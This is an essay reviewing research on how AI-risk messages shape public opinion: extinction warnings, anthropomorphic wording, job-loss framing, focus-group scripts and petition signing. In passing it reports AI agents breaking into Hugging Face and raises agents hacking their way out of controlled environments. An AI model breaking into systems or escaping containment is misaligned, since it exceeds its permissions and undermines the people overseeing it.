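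These results also suggest that people don't simply dismiss warnings of extinction. Reading a few headlines moved participants' ratings in the direction the headlines suggested, whereas Clearer Thinking's longer descriptions of 16 harms had no significant effect on overall concern. But people can believe a warning without acting on it, and although Hoes and Gilardi measured petition support and signing in their earlier work, their published results cover only capability, likelihood and impact.

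In the third experiment, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones but rated their impact about the same. This fits the suggestion that people put misuse ahead of rogue AI because it seems more likely, although the immediate harms also included job loss and bias. Oddly, extinction didn't score higher on impact. Some participants may have given high marks to any serious harm, which would leave little room on the scale to rate extinction higher.

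An experiment on individuals can't rule out that extinction warnings distract institutions. A newspaper has limited pages and a legislature has limited days, so extinction could displace other subjects even if no reader becomes less worried about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and leaves open whether extinction warnings affect research funding and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) is more sceptical of the distraction argument. In response to the version in which talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, it suggests that ChatGPT could have caused both the talk and the investment. It accepts, however, that technology executives could distract from current harms by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation.

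Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the debate shouldn't be "either-or". His experiments support that as advice about what to tell the public, but they don't show that governments can deal with every harm at once.

### Does human-sounding language create the fear?

Critics also say that loss-of-control warnings depend on describing software as if it were a person. If people fear rogue AI only because journalists write that it "thinks" and "decides", plainer language should reduce the fear. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this between January and May 2026 with 815 Americans who passed a reading test.

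Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages of edited articles about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Each set came in two versions. Participants given the language model articles read either that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants rated statements about losing control of AI, such as the claim that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI.

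Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 3 in favour of "no effect" means the results are three times as likely if the language has no effect as under the rival hypothesis. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on views about losing control. For language models alone, the evidence was inconclusive, and they are the more relevant case because few people imagine losing control of a film recommender. The experiment therefore makes a large, immediate effect unlikely, but years of reading that AI "wants" things could still have an effect.

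The remaining 97 participants read unedited articles about catastrophic risks, including a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Afterwards they took a more negative view of AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 for a change. Strong evidence, with a Bayes factor of about 37, also showed that they had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence on loss of control was again inconclusive, and moderate evidence suggested that views on AI replacing workers didn't change.

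The fall in confidence is awkward for advocates who use frightening material to build support for testing. People who think current tests are weak may demand better ones, but they may also decide that testing is pointless. The result is uncertain, because Hou and colleagues asked everyone one set of questions about testing before the reading and a different set after it. The later questions may draw more pessimistic answers, in which case confidence would seem to fall even if the articles had no effect. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable.

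### A common worry can make a weak message

Polls measure how many people already have a worry, but a campaign's success depends on how many more people it can persuade. In Anthropic's survey, 64% were worried about job loss and 27% about rogue AI. If a message on either subject convinced one in ten of the people who weren't yet worried, it would add 3.6 points to worry about job loss or 7.3 points to worry about rogue AI. People may be harder to convince about rogue AI, but the ranking doesn't show how much harder.

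Fear of losing the ability to think, for example, was the second most common worry in Anthropic's survey, and a similar category came first when Pew asked why people considered AI risky. Yet an argument that AI makes people dumber did poorly with focus groups, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Participants who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. The argument that AI is dehumanizing did much better.

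Engagious, a research company, held these groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and Engagious reports that the story had a sizable effect and made future catastrophes seem plausible to people who had doubted them.

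This suggests that advocates can overcome one of the obstacles Trippenbach and colleagues describe, the lack of a familiar example, without dropping the subject of losing control. Their own message test took place nine months before the break-in. However, the script for the second round of focus groups also differed in other ways. For instance, it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and used the new argument about dehumanization. Engagious does not report the number of participants and did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, so it isn't possible to say how much of the difference came from the hacking story.

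The company recommends beginning with jobs, children and privacy, moving to the break-in and then to catastrophic harm, and ending with specific rules. That is a version of the third approach. But participants in the first round supported all six proposed rules whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Advocates may not need to make people more afraid to win approval for a policy they already want, although more fear could make them care about it more.

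A statement can also be popular without mentioning any leading fear. Toscano and Stone showed voters several quotations about AI without saying whose they were. Sixty percent agreed with a remark by Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI should cultivate moral discernment, while 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against "the working man". Hawley's statement was closer to the public's fear of job loss, but it was also a sweeping attack on AI, whereas people could agree with the Pope's without taking a side. These results don't show whether the quotations changed anyone's opinion.

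### Saying yes and signing a petition

People also overstate what they will do. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, let participants sign a real petition on Change.org. Their experiment, in late 2024, randomly assigned 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or nothing. The pessimistic statement predicted job losses and worse working conditions, and promised policies to protect workers.

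That statement raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the share of people mentioning job losses by 12.1 points. The balanced statement raised demand by 4 points and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. A message about the public's most common fear can therefore increase support for government action.

Almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. The most popular petition also changed. In the group that read no statement, 17% were willing to sign a pessimistic petition, 16% a balanced one and 12% an optimistic one. Among people across the whole experiment who signed publicly, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% the pessimistic one. The two sets of figures cover different groups, but they are a reason not to choose a campaign's message by asking people what they would sign, which is close to what Trippenbach and colleagues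 did.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political subject reduced people's willingness to mobilise overall. People who read a statement that wasn't pessimistic were about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. The balanced statement had a similar drawback to the optimistic one, which advocates of the first approach could say they would never use. It also raised demand for intervention, so support for a policy can rise while willingness to act for it falls.

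In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own risk of unemployment with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. People may therefore try to deal with job loss privately, even though it was the theme that scored highest in the message test.

The people most inclined to act may also have different worries from everyone else. Trippenbach and colleagues used the five-country survey to identify 20 groups of people with similar attitudes, and recommended that campaigns concentrate on two. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" worry about their own jobs and often take part in protests. "World Guardians" vote and sign petitions but feel less exposed to job loss, and 57% of them were worried about AI making decisions in warfare. A campaign that relied on averages across the whole public could end up using the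 same message for both groups.

### Winning the wrong policy

A message can move people to act but lead them to support a policy that does little about the danger behind the campaign. When Battiston and colleagues asked participants which policies they preferred, those who had read about job losses were clearly more likely to favour a tax on robots than those who had read the optimistic statement. Support for constraints on big technology companies, the option closest to safety regulation, rose slightly and by a similar amount whichever statement people had read.

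Trippenbach and colleagues expect campaigners to make the connection deliberately, by presenting each harm as evidence that AI needs general oversight. They compare this with the way concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy came to be treated as one issue, "the environment", though they don't claim the same will happen with AI. Their proposal is most plausible for institutions. An agency created to check chatbots for dangers to children would have inspectors, legal powers and access to companies, and a government could later give it other work.

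The tests themselves wouldn't transfer so easily. Checking how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager doesn't show whether an agent would hack its way out of a controlled environment. A law that required only the first check would leave loss of control untested, yet it might convince voters that Congress had dealt with AI. The second approach is right that campaigners have to say at some point that they want tests for loss of control too.

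### Is it honest to choose messages by poll?

Advocates who privately consider extinction the greatest danger, but talk about children because that topic polls better, may mislead the public even if everything they say is true. People could join a campaign without knowing its main purpose and later find it demanding something they never wanted, such as a halt to the development of more powerful AI. A halt could even cause a recession, which people who joined to protect jobs would not want.

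The AI Policy Institute's press release *New Polling* (2026) leads with voters' support for guardrails and for keeping AI away from America's enemies. In eight states with competitive Senate races, 81% preferred guardrails and 6% preferred no regulation. The release discloses the institute's concern with "catastrophic risks posed by superintelligence" only in the description of the institute at the end, so a reader who stops early won't learn what motivates the group that paid for the poll.

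The usual reply is that choosing what to say first isn't deception. A doctor may talk to a smoker about breathlessness before mentioning cancer, and both are good reasons to stop. Many advocates also sincerely care about several harms. Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they hope campaigns on everyday harms will help to prevent catastrophic ones. But their paper is written for campaigners and policymakers, and the parents such campaigns are meant to reach are unlikely to read it.

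Advocates have little evidence that they need to avoid mentioning loss of control or extinction. The AI Policy Institute mentioned AI evading human control in its question about mandatory standards, and 78% of respondents still chose the standards. Hoes and Gilardi found that people who had just read about extinction were not consistently less concerned about immediate harms. A campaign can reasonably use polls to decide which of its concerns to raise first, provided that it tells supporters about the others before asking them to sign.
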